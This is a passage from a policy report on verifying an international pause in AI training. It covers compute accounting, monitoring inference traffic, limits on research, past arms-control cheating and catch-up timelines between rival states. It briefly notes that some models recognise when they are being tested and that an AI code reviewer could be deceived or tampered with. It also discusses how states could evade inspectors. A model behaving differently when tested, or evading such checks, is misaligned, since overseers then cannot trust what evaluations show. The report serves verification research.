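Most of Brenia's chips are in declared data centres, where its officials say the chips are being used to answer users' questions, which is called inference. An inspector can see the chips and measure their power use, but chips are busy during both training and inference. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell training from inference using measurements such as power consumption if a state was trying to disguise the work.

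The traffic between chips is more revealing. Chips in conventional training constantly exchange large sets of numerical updates, while a rack of chips running inference mostly receives and sends text. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts the capacity of the fast cables between racks at about 400 gigabytes a second, whereas a rack serving text needs roughly 20 kilobytes a second. Inspectors could remove those cables and limit each rack to 100 kilobytes a second, one four-millionth of the original capacity. This is close to the lowest limit possible without interfering with service to users. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar design in which a group of 128 chips keeps its fast internal connections but has only a very slow link to the outside.

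Such limits are weaker than they look because training has changed. In reinforcement learning, now a large part of frontier training, a model attempts tasks and developers adjust it according to the results. Most of the computation goes into generating attempts, which is inference. Checking only for the heavy traffic of older methods could therefore miss much of a modern training run. Inspectors probably could not rely only on a model's total training compute or on the share of chips used for training either, according to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*.

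A stronger check is to repeat some of the work. The operator declares which model it is running, and a device on the network cable records the inputs and outputs. Inspectors then run the declared model on a random sample of the inputs and compare the results with the recorded outputs. If the chips were doing something else, the outputs should not match.

When inspectors repeat a run, even honestly reported outputs don't always match, because small differences in how chips carry out arithmetic can change a model's answer. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, existing prototypes tolerate mismatches in about 1% of outputs. Inspectors would need to repeat the run more exactly, since false outputs could pass as ordinary errors however large the sample.

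Inspectors can also use compute accounting, which compares a data centre's declared work with its capacity. They estimate how many chip-hours the declared inference needs and subtract that from the number available. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for all but a few thousand, too few are left for a large training run.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes three levels of assurance, any one of which would probably make training with current methods impractical:

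- Inspectors account for more than 95% of the computation or memory in the data centre.
- They wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a secretly trained model cannot build up there.
- They repeat outputs so accurately that hidden data could make up less than 0.01% of the traffic, a hundred times better than the prototypes.

Accounting for 95% of computation would not be enough to enforce a limit as low as the MIRI draft's. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, the remaining 5% is equivalent to 500 chips, enough to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about two months. The 95% level is meant to stop declared data centres from adding much to a secret frontier project that already has chips elsewhere. To enforce the draft's limit, inspectors would need a much smaller margin of error or other checks alongside the accounting.

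When the analysis first appeared, its author knew of no demonstration that reached any of the three levels. A later note described accounting for memory and repeating outputs as probably workable, and predicted that developers would build some prototypes within months. Even if they succeed, the author expects the benefit to last perhaps a year or more before someone finds training methods that need less communication. It might not last as long if AI systems do the research.

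Rerunning a model to check its outputs also requires giving someone access to the model, which is worth stealing, and to users' private conversations. Harack and colleagues propose installing specialised monitoring hardware and building a neutral data centre, inspected by both sides, where computers could repeat the work without revealing it. Scher and Thiergart agree that such a data centre is needed but think it would be difficult to achieve. Baker and colleagues describe two other approaches. Security features in the chips could record what the chips compute, or external sensors could measure physical signs such as power use for comparison with the declared work. Some AI chips already have such security features, but rivals might not trust the supplier.

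Estimates of how long these tools would take to develop range from one to five years. According to Astral Codex Ten, the technology in the AI Futures Project's plan is one to two years away. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one type of tamper-resistant monitoring device in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Harack and colleagues say that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. These estimates don't necessarily conflict, because the shorter ones concern particular devices and the longer one concerns a complete system that could withstand a hostile state. Baker and colleagues warn that a violator could probably get round both chip-based and external monitoring until researchers solve substantial technical problems.

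Much of the supporting infrastructure has also not been built yet. IFP, a US think tank, has proposed a consortium of government and industry to develop verification technology, shared hardware for testing it, prize competitions and a fully verifiable data centre. According to the AI Futures Project's list of further research for *Plan A*, some work has begun on converting existing data centres so that they can run only inference. Until such projects are finished, governments would have to rely on access to data centres. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors who can enter a data centre and examine its equipment can often make up for missing technology.

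### Research that needs few chips

Hardware checks are poor at detecting research. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett of the innovations behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of them with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP. That is half the number of chips at which the MIRI draft would require registration and a tenth of the training compute it would allow without approval. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

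However, a method that works in a small experiment often fails in a large one, so researchers eventually have to test it on more chips. Larger tests are easier to detect, and a violator with few chips of its own might want to run them in a declared data centre. Inspectors could therefore review the code of every large training run for new methods. This might reveal the results of secret research even if inspectors never found the laboratory, but not if Brenia used the results only in its hidden data centre.

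Scher lists 28 mechanisms for enforcing limits on research, in four groups. Eight target covert projects and include whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants and sting operations. Twelve apply to declared organisations, such as AI companies, whose staff could easily do forbidden work. Inspectors might station auditors there, monitor work computers, approve research plans in advance, or have an AI system search the company's code for violations. Five concern the use of declared chips, and three aim to stop dangerous algorithms, data or models from spreading. Scher says five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. One is for national leaders to declare publicly that secret AI research is a serious offence, even when a superior orders it.

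Whistleblower programmes, interviews and traditional intelligence work could begin with little preparation. Compliance statements signed by several employees could too, though Scher thinks a competent violator would have false ones signed. Most checks on how chips are used need considerable research first. Automated code review is among the most promising methods for declared organisations, because it could report violations without showing inspectors the company's secrets. But inspectors would need proof that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had deceived or tampered with the AI reviewer.

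Inspectors would also have reason to investigate if a company's models became much more capable while its computing and methods were supposedly fixed. They could detect this only in models they were able to test, and researchers cannot accurately predict how capable a model should be. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested.

Criminal penalties would deter many researchers. Scher guesses that they would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. It is also an average across everyone affected, and researchers working under orders at a state laboratory would have little reason to fear their own country's courts.

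For now, a secret programme needs human experts, whom intelligence services can watch and persuade to talk. Scher expects that to change as AI systems take over more of the research. Anyone with chips and a sufficiently capable model could then run many copies of an artificial researcher, leaving few employees to watch or interview. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem even for a ban on research, since they could run both the experiments and the AI researchers. He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence are the best ways to find them, but is unsure how easily countries could verify research limits overall. He also warns that governments could use several of the verification mechanisms for political repression.

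### Combining the checks

Several imperfect checks can together make detection likely. Suppose a chip count, a search for unusual buildings and power use, and a whistleblower programme each have a 30% chance of exposing Brenia's hidden data centre in a given year. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the chance that at least one exposes it is about 66%.

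Real checks are unlikely to be fully independent. A state's security service might falsify chip records, choose a building that attracts no attention and select only loyal staff, all for the same project. Suppose that 40% of secret projects are hidden well enough to evade all three checks, and that each check has a 50% chance of finding any other project in the first year. Each check then finds 30% of all secret projects that year. Together they find about 53%, compared with about 66% if their failures were independent. The difference grows the longer the checks continue.

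| Years of searching | Projects found if the checks are independent | Projects found if 40% are hidden from all three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 53% |
| 2 | 88% | 59% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 60% |

If the checks are independent, inspectors eventually find almost every hidden project, but if the checks share a blind spot, inspectors never find more than 60% of them, however long they look. After several years without a discovery, they might conclude that nobody is cheating when the remaining projects are the ones their checks cannot detect.

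These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real rates for secret AI training. The nearest figure, Epoch AI's 25% for smuggled chips, is a guess based on other crimes. Checks can also reinforce each other, as when an intelligence service uses a gap in the chip count to decide where to look, or a whistleblower gives inspectors an address. But using several checks also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of the three checks independently produces a false alarm about an innocent state in 5% of years, at least one will do so in about 14% of years.

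Baker and colleagues describe their chip-based, external and personnel-based methods as largely independent, but consider only the personnel-based ones close to ready. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both fail if everyone in a small, loyal team keeps quiet, and intelligence services may also struggle to detect such a team. Aldova therefore needs evidence that Brenia's staff and security service do not control, such as production records from chip factories in other countries.

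## Cheating in past arms agreements

States have often cheated on arms agreements, and enough archives have since opened to compare what they did with what others knew at the time. Five well-documented cases involve cheating by Germany, the Soviet Union (twice), Iraq and North Korea. In a sixth case, the United States and Britain accused Iraq in 2002 of keeping weapons it no longer had.

### A radar and a network of laboratories

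The Soviet Union broke two 1972 arms treaties at the same time. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty with the United States limited defences against nuclear missiles, so that neither country would feel safe enough to attack first. It allowed large early-warning radars only along a country's borders and facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country could also direct interceptor missiles. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force from 1975, banned developing or producing biological weapons but did not provide for inspections.

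In July 1983 an American spy satellite detected a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It stood more than 465 miles from the nearest border and faced across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory. Work on it had begun about four years earlier. American satellites could pick out objects four inches across, but cloud and the long Arctic night delayed the discovery, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*.

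When the Soviet government could no longer hide the building, it lied about its purpose and said the radar was for tracking spacecraft. Some officials knew this was false. Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party staff member, conceded in a December 1986 note, which George Washington University later published, that the antenna faced the wrong way and contradicted the treaty. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted the violation to parliament in October 1989. He implied that the military had misled the country's leaders about the station, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989).

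The biological programme stayed hidden much longer. The Soviet Union began expanding the programme at about the time it signed the convention, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. From the mid-1970s much of the work was done in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 64 people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention in 1984, but part of its case concerned supposed toxin attacks in South-East Asia, which many scientists came to doubt.

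Firm evidence came in late October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain. His account showed that the programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Even then the Soviet government did not confess. In *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, Hoffman (2010) used internal documents to reconstruct what happened next. The British and American ambassadors protested in Moscow on 14 May 1990. The next day the Politburo member in charge of military industry sent President Mikhail Gorbachev a misleading account of the programme. That summer Shevardnadze's talking points for a meeting with the US secretary of state included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." British and American experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and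 left more suspicious.

Shevardnadze had admitted to the radar only days before Pasechnik defected, and an American official had welcomed the admission as a reason for greater confidence in Moscow. That confidence was misplaced, because Shevardnadze went on denying the larger violation.

### Cheating under inspection

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned conscription, tanks, submarines and an air force. German nationalists saw the limits as an attempt to keep the country permanently defenceless, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Versailles Treaty Military Clauses*. Time's *Momentous Transition* described how an Allied commission of about 200 officers toured German garrisons, forts and factories for seven years. The treaty required Germany to report its munitions depots to the commission, so the inspectors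 began with what Germany chose to declare.

General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the German army from 1920 to 1926, looked for a partner outside the inspectors' reach. He found one in Soviet Russia, the only other European state as hostile to the post-war order, according to War on the Rocks' *Sowing the Wind*. German pilots later trained at Lipetsk and tank crews near Kazan. In Germany, the army kept its banned general staff under another name.

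The inspectors did find breaches. In January 1925 the Allies cited them as a reason to keep troops in the Cologne area, but the troops left about a year later. In December 1926 the Manchester Guardian exposed the cooperation with the Soviet Union. The Allies nevertheless withdrew the commission the following month and left the task to the League of Nations, which kept no permanent inspectors in Germany. In March 1935 Adolf Hitler announced an air force and conscription. Three months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy far larger than Versailles allowed.

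Iraq had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected its declared nuclear material. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to those the inspectors visited, and the agency did not notice. The programme became known only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave inspectors the power to go almost anywhere.

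Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains why the International Atomic Energy Agency's ordinary inspections missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. The negotiators who designed the inspections had reportedly assumed that national intelligence agencies would find and report any secret plant, and that few countries could master every stage of making nuclear fuel. They also thought that governments would never accept searches of undeclared sites and that the agency had no good way to find them. After 1991 the agency began taking environmental samples and drew up an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit a much wider range of places. But each state has to ratify the protocol separately, and some never have.

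The inspectors did much better in North Korea. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. IAEA inspectors took samples from the plant and measured their americium, which builds up slowly in separated plutonium and so shows how long ago the separation took place. The results indicated several separations over a few years, so North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it admitted. The United States also gave the agency intelligence on suspected undeclared sites.

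The false declaration was discovered within a few months, but the finding did not show how much plutonium was missing or where it was. North Korea refused further access and announced in 1993 that it would leave the treaty. Baker judges that a 1994 agreement with the United States probably slowed the programme for several years, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

### The false finding of 2002–03

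After the 1991 war the Security Council banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In autumn 2002 the American and British governments claimed that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. UN inspectors returned that November, made several hundred visits and found no such programme. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that his inspectors had seen no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began thirteen days later. An American-led search team spent more than a year looking for the weapons, then concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles and had abandoned its nuclear programme in 1991.

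Several errors suggested that Iraq still had banned weapons programmes. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball invented a story about mobile biological laboratories. American analysts mistook aluminium rocket tubes for parts of uranium centrifuges. Iraq had also secretly destroyed many of its old weapons in 1991 without keeping full records, so it could not prove that they were gone.

Iraq's earlier cheating made its denials hard to believe. *Long Term Deception*, a CIA article on German rearmament, advises against ignoring such a history. It argues that a British analyst assessing German air power in 1938 would have been unwise to look back only as far as Hitler's rise to power. That advice was sound for Germany, but in 2002, interpreting new evidence in light of past deception helped persuade analysts that Iraq was hiding something.

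Defectors were important in both the Soviet and the Iraqi cases. Pasechnik, the Soviet defector, told the truth. He had directed an institute, his account fitted the deaths in Sverdlovsk, and a second senior defector supported it in 1992. Curveball, the Iraqi defector, lied, and American analysts had not interviewed him themselves before the war because German intelligence controlled access to him.

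### How long the cheating lasted and what others did

The approximate times below run from the start of the forbidden work or of the ban, whichever came later, to the first firm evidence.

| Case | Forbidden activity | How the state hid it | What exposed it | Time to firm evidence | What the others did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany after 1919 | Larger army, air force, tanks, conscription | Disguised units; training in Soviet Russia | Inspection, then a newspaper | 5 years | Delayed a troop withdrawal, then removed the inspectors |
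| Soviet biological weapons | Developing and producing them | Civilian institutes | Defector | 14 years | Protested in private; negotiated visits |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Early-warning radar away from the border | False purpose | Satellite | 4 years | Protested; made its removal a condition of a new treaty |
| Iraq before 1991 | Nuclear weapons programme | Secret plants, some beside declared ones | War, then inspection | About 10 years | Dismantled the programme; strengthened inspections |
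| North Korea, 1992 | Undeclared plutonium | False declaration; undeclared sites | Sampling and intelligence | A few months | Negotiated a freeze |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | No stockpiles to hide | False intelligence | No valid finding | Invaded |

Outsiders found the radar ten years sooner than they obtained firm evidence about the biological laboratories. The radar's shape and direction revealed its purpose, whereas identifying the purpose of an ordinary-looking factory required an inspector inside it. Iraq kept the purpose of its large industrial plants secret for about a decade, so size alone does not give a site away. The Biological Weapons Convention also gave nobody the right to inspect a suspicious institute, which may explain part of the fourteen-year delay in obtaining evidence about the laboratories.

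Detecting a violation often led to little action. The United States immediately called the Krasnoyarsk radar a violation, but its officials could not agree on a response. Some in the Pentagon wanted "offsetting violations", the arms control agency wanted Moscow to settle old charges before any new treaty, and the State Department wanted clearer treaty language. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that a Pentagon-led study of possible responses was due a week before the 1988 presidential election, which made a major decision before the vote unlikely.

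Washington eventually turned to other leverage. It refused to conclude a strategic weapons treaty, which Moscow wanted, until the Soviet Union dismantled the radar (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). Construction stopped in October 1988. Evidence of dismantling appeared only in May 1990 (Los Angeles Times, *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990), almost seven years after the satellite detected the station.

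This delay did little harm, because the radar never went into operation and the United States could watch its progress by satellite. Waiting is much more dangerous if Aldova suspects that Brenia is secretly training a model, since Aldova cannot see how close the model is to completion.

The biological weapons case shows how other interests can delay a response even when the evidence is good. President George H. W. Bush met Gorbachev in Malta about five weeks after Pasechnik defected and did not mention the programme. Hoffman notes that Germany's future and Gorbachev's weakening hold on power were more pressing. The formal protest came more than six months after the defection. Aldova might hesitate for a similar reason, since accusing Brenia could destroy a pause that Aldova still wants.

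### How well the comparison fits AI

Satellites can see a new data centre with its own power supply, just as they could see the Krasnoyarsk radar. But the data centre's shape does not reveal its use, so a declared data centre is more like Iraq's inspected nuclear sites, where forbidden work went on beside permitted work.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. American inspectors could tell them apart with radiation detectors because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses this case to argue that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent method for detecting harmful behaviour in advance.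 This objection is strongest against a pause that limits what models can do. Inspectors would have something to count if a pause limited chips or training compute, although the methods for checking what the chips are doing remain immature.

Counting chips is most like accounting for nuclear material. One advantage with AI is that a handful of companies make all the advanced chips, whereas uranium mines and nuclear plants are more widely spread. A serious disadvantage is that chips are not radioactive, so border detectors cannot pick them up, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A training run also does not scatter particles like those inspectors use to find where someone has enriched uranium. North Korea could not remove all the evidence of its past plutonium work, but Brenia could wipe its computers and claim that its chips had been idle.

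Research on algorithms looks most like the Soviet biological programme, and may be even easier to hide. Scher argues that AI research is harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because only its chips and data centres have a notable physical footprint, and much of the research needs few chips. He adds that researchers benefit from keeping records of their ideas and experiments, which searches could recover. The Soviet documents show how useful such records are and how hard they are to get in time, since historians read them only after the programme had been running for decades.

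Biopreparat can also be used to estimate how likely insiders are to reveal a secret program. The Federation of American Scientists puts the number of Biopreparat's experts on deadly pathogens at between 1,000 and 2,000. If 1,000 of them worked there for fourteen years before Pasechnik defected, and nobody else informed foreign governments, the rate was one informant per 14,000 person-years, or about 0.007% per person each year. At that rate, a secret AI project with 500 staff would have about a 3.5% chance of producing an informant in a given year. This estimate is crude because it rests on a single defection, and intelligence services may have had other informants whose names are still secret. Soviet scientists also had far fewer chances to travel than most AI researchers do now. Still, 3.5% is far below the 39% in the earlier example of a carefully selected staff.

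AI also differs from nuclear weapons in how much inspectors can undo after they discover cheating. Inspectors in Iraq could destroy equipment and remove nuclear material, and Iraq would have needed years to replace them. If inspectors close Brenia's data centre after it has finished training a model, they cannot be sure that nobody has copied the model's parameters elsewhere, so late detection may be almost as bad as none. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, notes that the release of trained models has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine hardware-based controls.

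### Baker's case for qualified optimism

Despite these differences, Baker thinks governments could reduce the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements to a level they have managed with nuclear weapons. He limits the claim to rules on AI development that uses very large numbers of specialised chips. It also depends on preparing methods that let inspectors check hardware securely without exposing private data, and an initial inspection system that governments can strengthen quickly. He did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team.

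Baker answers the likely objections. Governments might refuse to disclose where their data centres are, but almost all states have disclosed their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. Companies might fear that inspectors would steal secrets, but under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted warheads under soft covers that hid their design. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting large AI data centres would cost about as much as the nuclear inspections that states already accept, or less.

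The strongest systems for verifying nuclear agreements grew out of weaker ones. In the early 1970s the Soviet Union rejected inspections as espionage, so its first agreements with the United States relied on satellites and other national intelligence. The INF Treaty introduced inspections of intermediate-range missiles, and a later treaty extended inspections to long-range missiles. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited AI inspection system rather than waiting for a complete one.

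The track record he cites is encouraging but thin. He examined three kinds of nuclear agreement and found that the strongest widely used inspection system of each kind has had no known major failure. But those systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. The Additional Protocol, for example, has hardly been tested against a secret weapons programme. The one known exception is Iran, where inspectors found traces of uranium at three undeclared sites. The lack of known major failures may mean that strong inspections deter cheating, or only that few of the inspected states wanted to cheat.

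The IAEA depends heavily on national intelligence agencies to find undeclared nuclear facilities. It has investigated such facilities in four states. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from these agencies. The fourth state was Iraq, after its defeat. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on American and Chinese intelligence in the same way, and either country might withhold information or provide false information.

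Confirming that a state is hiding nothing takes time. The IAEA reported for 2021 that it was still evaluating possible undeclared nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 states that had accepted both its standard inspections and the Additional Protocol. If a pause depends on proof that nobody is cheating, its drafters should expect similar delays.

Later work questions whether there is time to repeat the nuclear approach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the nuclear inspection system took decades to build and still has significant gaps, while AI is improving much faster. The IAEA received its stronger powers only after Iraq had come close to building a bomb. Baker's proposal for flexible rules is partly meant to avoid a similar delay, but governments would have to grant the necessary powers before the first serious failure.

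### What the historical record leaves out

The record leaves out cheating that has not been discovered, so the known cases understate how long cheating usually takes to detect. The five known cases average about 6.7 years, counting North Korea as half a year. If two other states had each cheated undetected for 30 years, the average for all seven would be at least 13.4 years.

Baker gives two reasons to think few nuclear weapons programmes remain secret. States that build nuclear weapons for deterrence or prestige usually want others to know about them, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors did. But two of the ten states that acquired nuclear weapons, Israel and South Africa, did not announce them promptly. A state with a secret AI model might have less reason to reveal it, because it could use the model for research or espionage without telling anyone. Biological weapons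 may be a better comparison, since the Soviet Union had promised not to have a biological weapons programme and gained nothing from revealing the one it had.

The six cases also can't be used to estimate how often states cheat or how often inspectors succeed, because they are famous for having gone badly wrong. Agreements that states quietly obeyed attract less attention. False suspicions are also easily forgotten unless they lead to a war. In 1998, for example, American officials suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ni. After months of negotiation, inspectors entered in May 1999 and found empty tunnels.

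## How long the other side has to respond

In most of the documented cases, outsiders took years to obtain firm evidence of cheating. Aldova can tolerate a delay like that only if Brenia would need even longer to secretly reach the level at which Aldova paused. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to calculate this catch-up time. Gan imagines a leader that has just built AI able to automate machine-learning engineering, and a follower six months behind. At full speed, the leader would need another 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Instead, both sides agree to pause, and the follower secretly continues.

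### How a six-month lag becomes twelve months

The follower's own researchers and chips advance it at a steady speed, a. It also copies the leader, for example by using the leader's published methods or training on the output of the leader's models. Gan assumes that copying closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap each month, so when the gap is G, the follower advances by a + δG per month.

While the leader keeps moving, there is always something new to copy. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks and the gain from copying shrinks with it, until the follower has only its own research to rely on. The follower draws level after T* months:

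T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

G₀ is the gap when the leader stops, and u is the follower's initial gain from copying divided by its gain from research.

Suppose the gap is 100 points and the follower is gaining 16.7 points a month when the leader stops. At that speed, it would catch up in six months. In the simplest version of Gan's model, about 13.3 of those points come from copying and 3.4 from research, so u is about 3.9 and δ about 0.133. After six months the follower has closed only 69 points, because copying has slowed to about 4 points a month. The last 31 points take another six months. The formula also gives 12 months, since ln(4.9) is 1.59 and 1.59 divided by 0.133 is about 12.

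However, Gan's model assumes the twelve months. Gan took that figure and the US lead from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 blog post by the AI Futures Project. It puts the US lead over China at 4 to 8 months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from American models and methods. Gan calculated that, for both figures to be true, copying has to supply 80% of the follower's initial progress if the lead is six months, 94% if it is four months and 58% if it is eight. Nobody has measured the real share, and the post says its proposals took "the better part of a week".

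Copying may also explain why the AI Futures Project estimates a year while Scher and colleagues estimate six months. Six months would be right if the follower gained nothing from copying and kept advancing at its old speed.

### Why the window shrinks when nobody seems to advance

Aldova cannot use the whole catch-up time, because restarting a training programme takes time. The response window is the catch-up time minus the restart delay, and a finding that arrives after the window closes is too late to keep Aldova ahead.

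The window for responding gets shorter as the pause goes on. In the simple formula, the follower's research speed is constant, but in Gan's full model, the follower's computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause that everyone obeys. Companies still want chips to serve users, and a cheat can divert some of those chips to research. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of computing power. A secret programme that starts two years into the pause has 16 times as much computing power as one that starts on the first day, so its own research runs four times as fast. Throughout those two years, Aldova sees the same gap between the two countries' best models.

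| Months into the pause when secret training starts | Catch-up time in months | Latest useful finding if restarting takes two months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 10.0 months later |
| 6 | 10.25 | 8.25 months later |
| 12 | 8.61 | 6.6 months later |
| 18 | 7.10 | 5.1 months later |
| 24 | 5.74 | 3.7 months later |

An inspectorate that always finds cheating within ten months is therefore just fast enough at the start of the pause and too slow a year later. Gan suggests that a long agreement should require faster detection as time passes, or schedule an earlier restart. Either would be demanding. Of the five proven cases of cheating on past arms agreements, only North Korea's false declaration was discovered within a year.

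How much catch-up time shrinks depends heavily on the supply of chips. Gan also tried a scenario in which AI takes twice as long to progress from automating engineering to surpassing all human scientists, and catch-up time after two years was almost the same, at 5.80 months. But if the follower's stock of chips stopped growing when the pause began, catch-up time would stay at about 15 months, by this report's calculation from Gan's full equations, because nothing else in the model changes while both sides obey the pause. That is longer than Gan's figure of 12 months, which includes the chips that the follower adds while catching up. A limit on chip production could therefore prevent the shrinkage. The MIRI draft provides for tracking new chips but not for stopping their production.

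It is also hard to believe that the stock of chips could keep doubling every six months through a long pause. In five years it would grow about a thousandfold. Catch-up time would then be about one month, by my calculation from Gan's full equations, but chip factories and power grids may not be able to expand that fast. On the other hand, Gan assumes that a pause freezes research as well as training. If researchers can still publish better methods, a secret programme can use them, and the window may close faster than the table shows.

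### Rivals with similar computing power

Gan's follower does its own research only as fast as the leader would with 1.7% of the leader's compute, and it keeps pace mainly by copying. A follower with more compute depends less on copying, so it slows down less as it approaches the leader's frozen level. Its research also speeds up as chips accumulate.

In the table, the follower is always six months behind, but how it makes progress varies. Gan gives the follower's research speed relative to the leader's, and the second column converts this into compute using the square-root rule.

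| Initial progress from copying | Research compute relative to the leader's | Catch-up at the start (months) | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 1.7% | 12.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| 61% | about 7% | 9.1 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| 41% | about 18% | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| None | 50% | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| None | 100% | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

China may be closer to the second or third row than to the first. Epoch AI's chip estimates imply that China had about 9% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, which means it had at least a tenth as much as the United States. If Chinese researchers used their chips about as well as American researchers did, the catch-up time at the start of a pause would be closer to eight or nine months than to twelve.

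If the two countries are equally capable when they stop, a country that cheats is ahead at once, so catch-up time is zero. The other country has until that lead becomes decisive to respond. Suppose that happens once the cheating country has made as much progress as a full-speed programme makes in its first year. The other country then has 12 months if the cheating starts on the first day of the pause, 7.0 months if it starts a year later, and 3.9 months if it starts after two years.

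Brenia has the same problem if Aldova cheats. In his main example, Gan assumes the follower has 12 months to respond to secret training by the leader. When he measures that time as he does for two equal countries, it also falls to 3.9 months after two years.

### A small hidden project

All these figures assume that the follower can run its whole national programme in secret. That might be possible if nobody inspected anything. If inspectors watched the declared data centres, the follower could secretly use only the chips it had hidden, which would probably be a small share of the total.

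Gan doesn't model such a project. The figures below are this report's own calculations using his constant-speed formula. They assume that research speed is proportional to the square root of compute and that the hidden project copies the leader as fast as the whole country could.

| Hidden share of the follower's compute | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| 100% | 12 months |
| 10% | about 20 months |
| 5% | about 22 months |
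| 2% | about 25 months |
| 0.5% | about 30 months |

With 2% of the compute, the follower's own research slows to about a seventh of its former speed, which in the earlier example means 0.5 points a month instead of 3.4. This raises u from 3.9 to about 28, so the time becomes ln(29) / 0.133, or about 25 months. For China at the end of 2025, 2% would have been roughly 40,000 H100-equivalents. Brenia's hidden data centre, with 10,000 H100-equivalents, would have been 0.5% of China's compute.

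Hiding only 2% of the chips gives the other side about twice as long to respond, rather than fifty times as long, because most of the secret project's progress comes from copying. Even a project this small closes more than four-fifths of the gap in its first year.

The catch-up time depends heavily on the assumptions. If research speed fell in proportion to compute instead of to the square root of compute, catch-up would take about 40 months. If the hidden stock of chips doubled every six months, as in Gan's full model, catch-up would take about 23 months, or 15 for a project that began two years into the pause. A secret project would struggle to expand that quickly, because each delivery of chips could expose it.

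The assumption about copying matters most. A small project probably couldn't copy as fast as a whole country, because turning a published method or another model's answers into a working model takes chips. With no copying at all, the project with 2% of the compute would need more than 17 years. But if spies stole the leader's finished model, the follower would catch up immediately. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from secure against an attack by a state.

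Protecting models and methods can therefore give the others more time to respond. When Gan halves the rate of copying in his full model, catch-up time at the start of the pause rises from 12 to 14.9 months. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter instead raises it from 12 to 13.5 months. For the hidden project with 2% of the compute, halving the copying rate has a much larger effect under the constant-speed formula, extending catch-up time from 25 months to about 41.

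This conflicts with openness. Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed US-Chinese agreement, developers would publish all their AI research. Each side could then check the other's declared projects more easily, but a hidden project would have more to copy.

### Why being overtaken may not mean losing

Gan treats the useful response time as ending when the follower passes the leader's frozen level. But one of his results makes this less alarming. If the follower trains secretly from the first day of a 36-month pause and nobody notices, it passes the leader after 12 months and stays ahead for the remaining two years. The leader then restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6.

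Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed. The leader now has 64 times as many chips as when the pause began, so it can make 18 months' worth of progress in less than four months.

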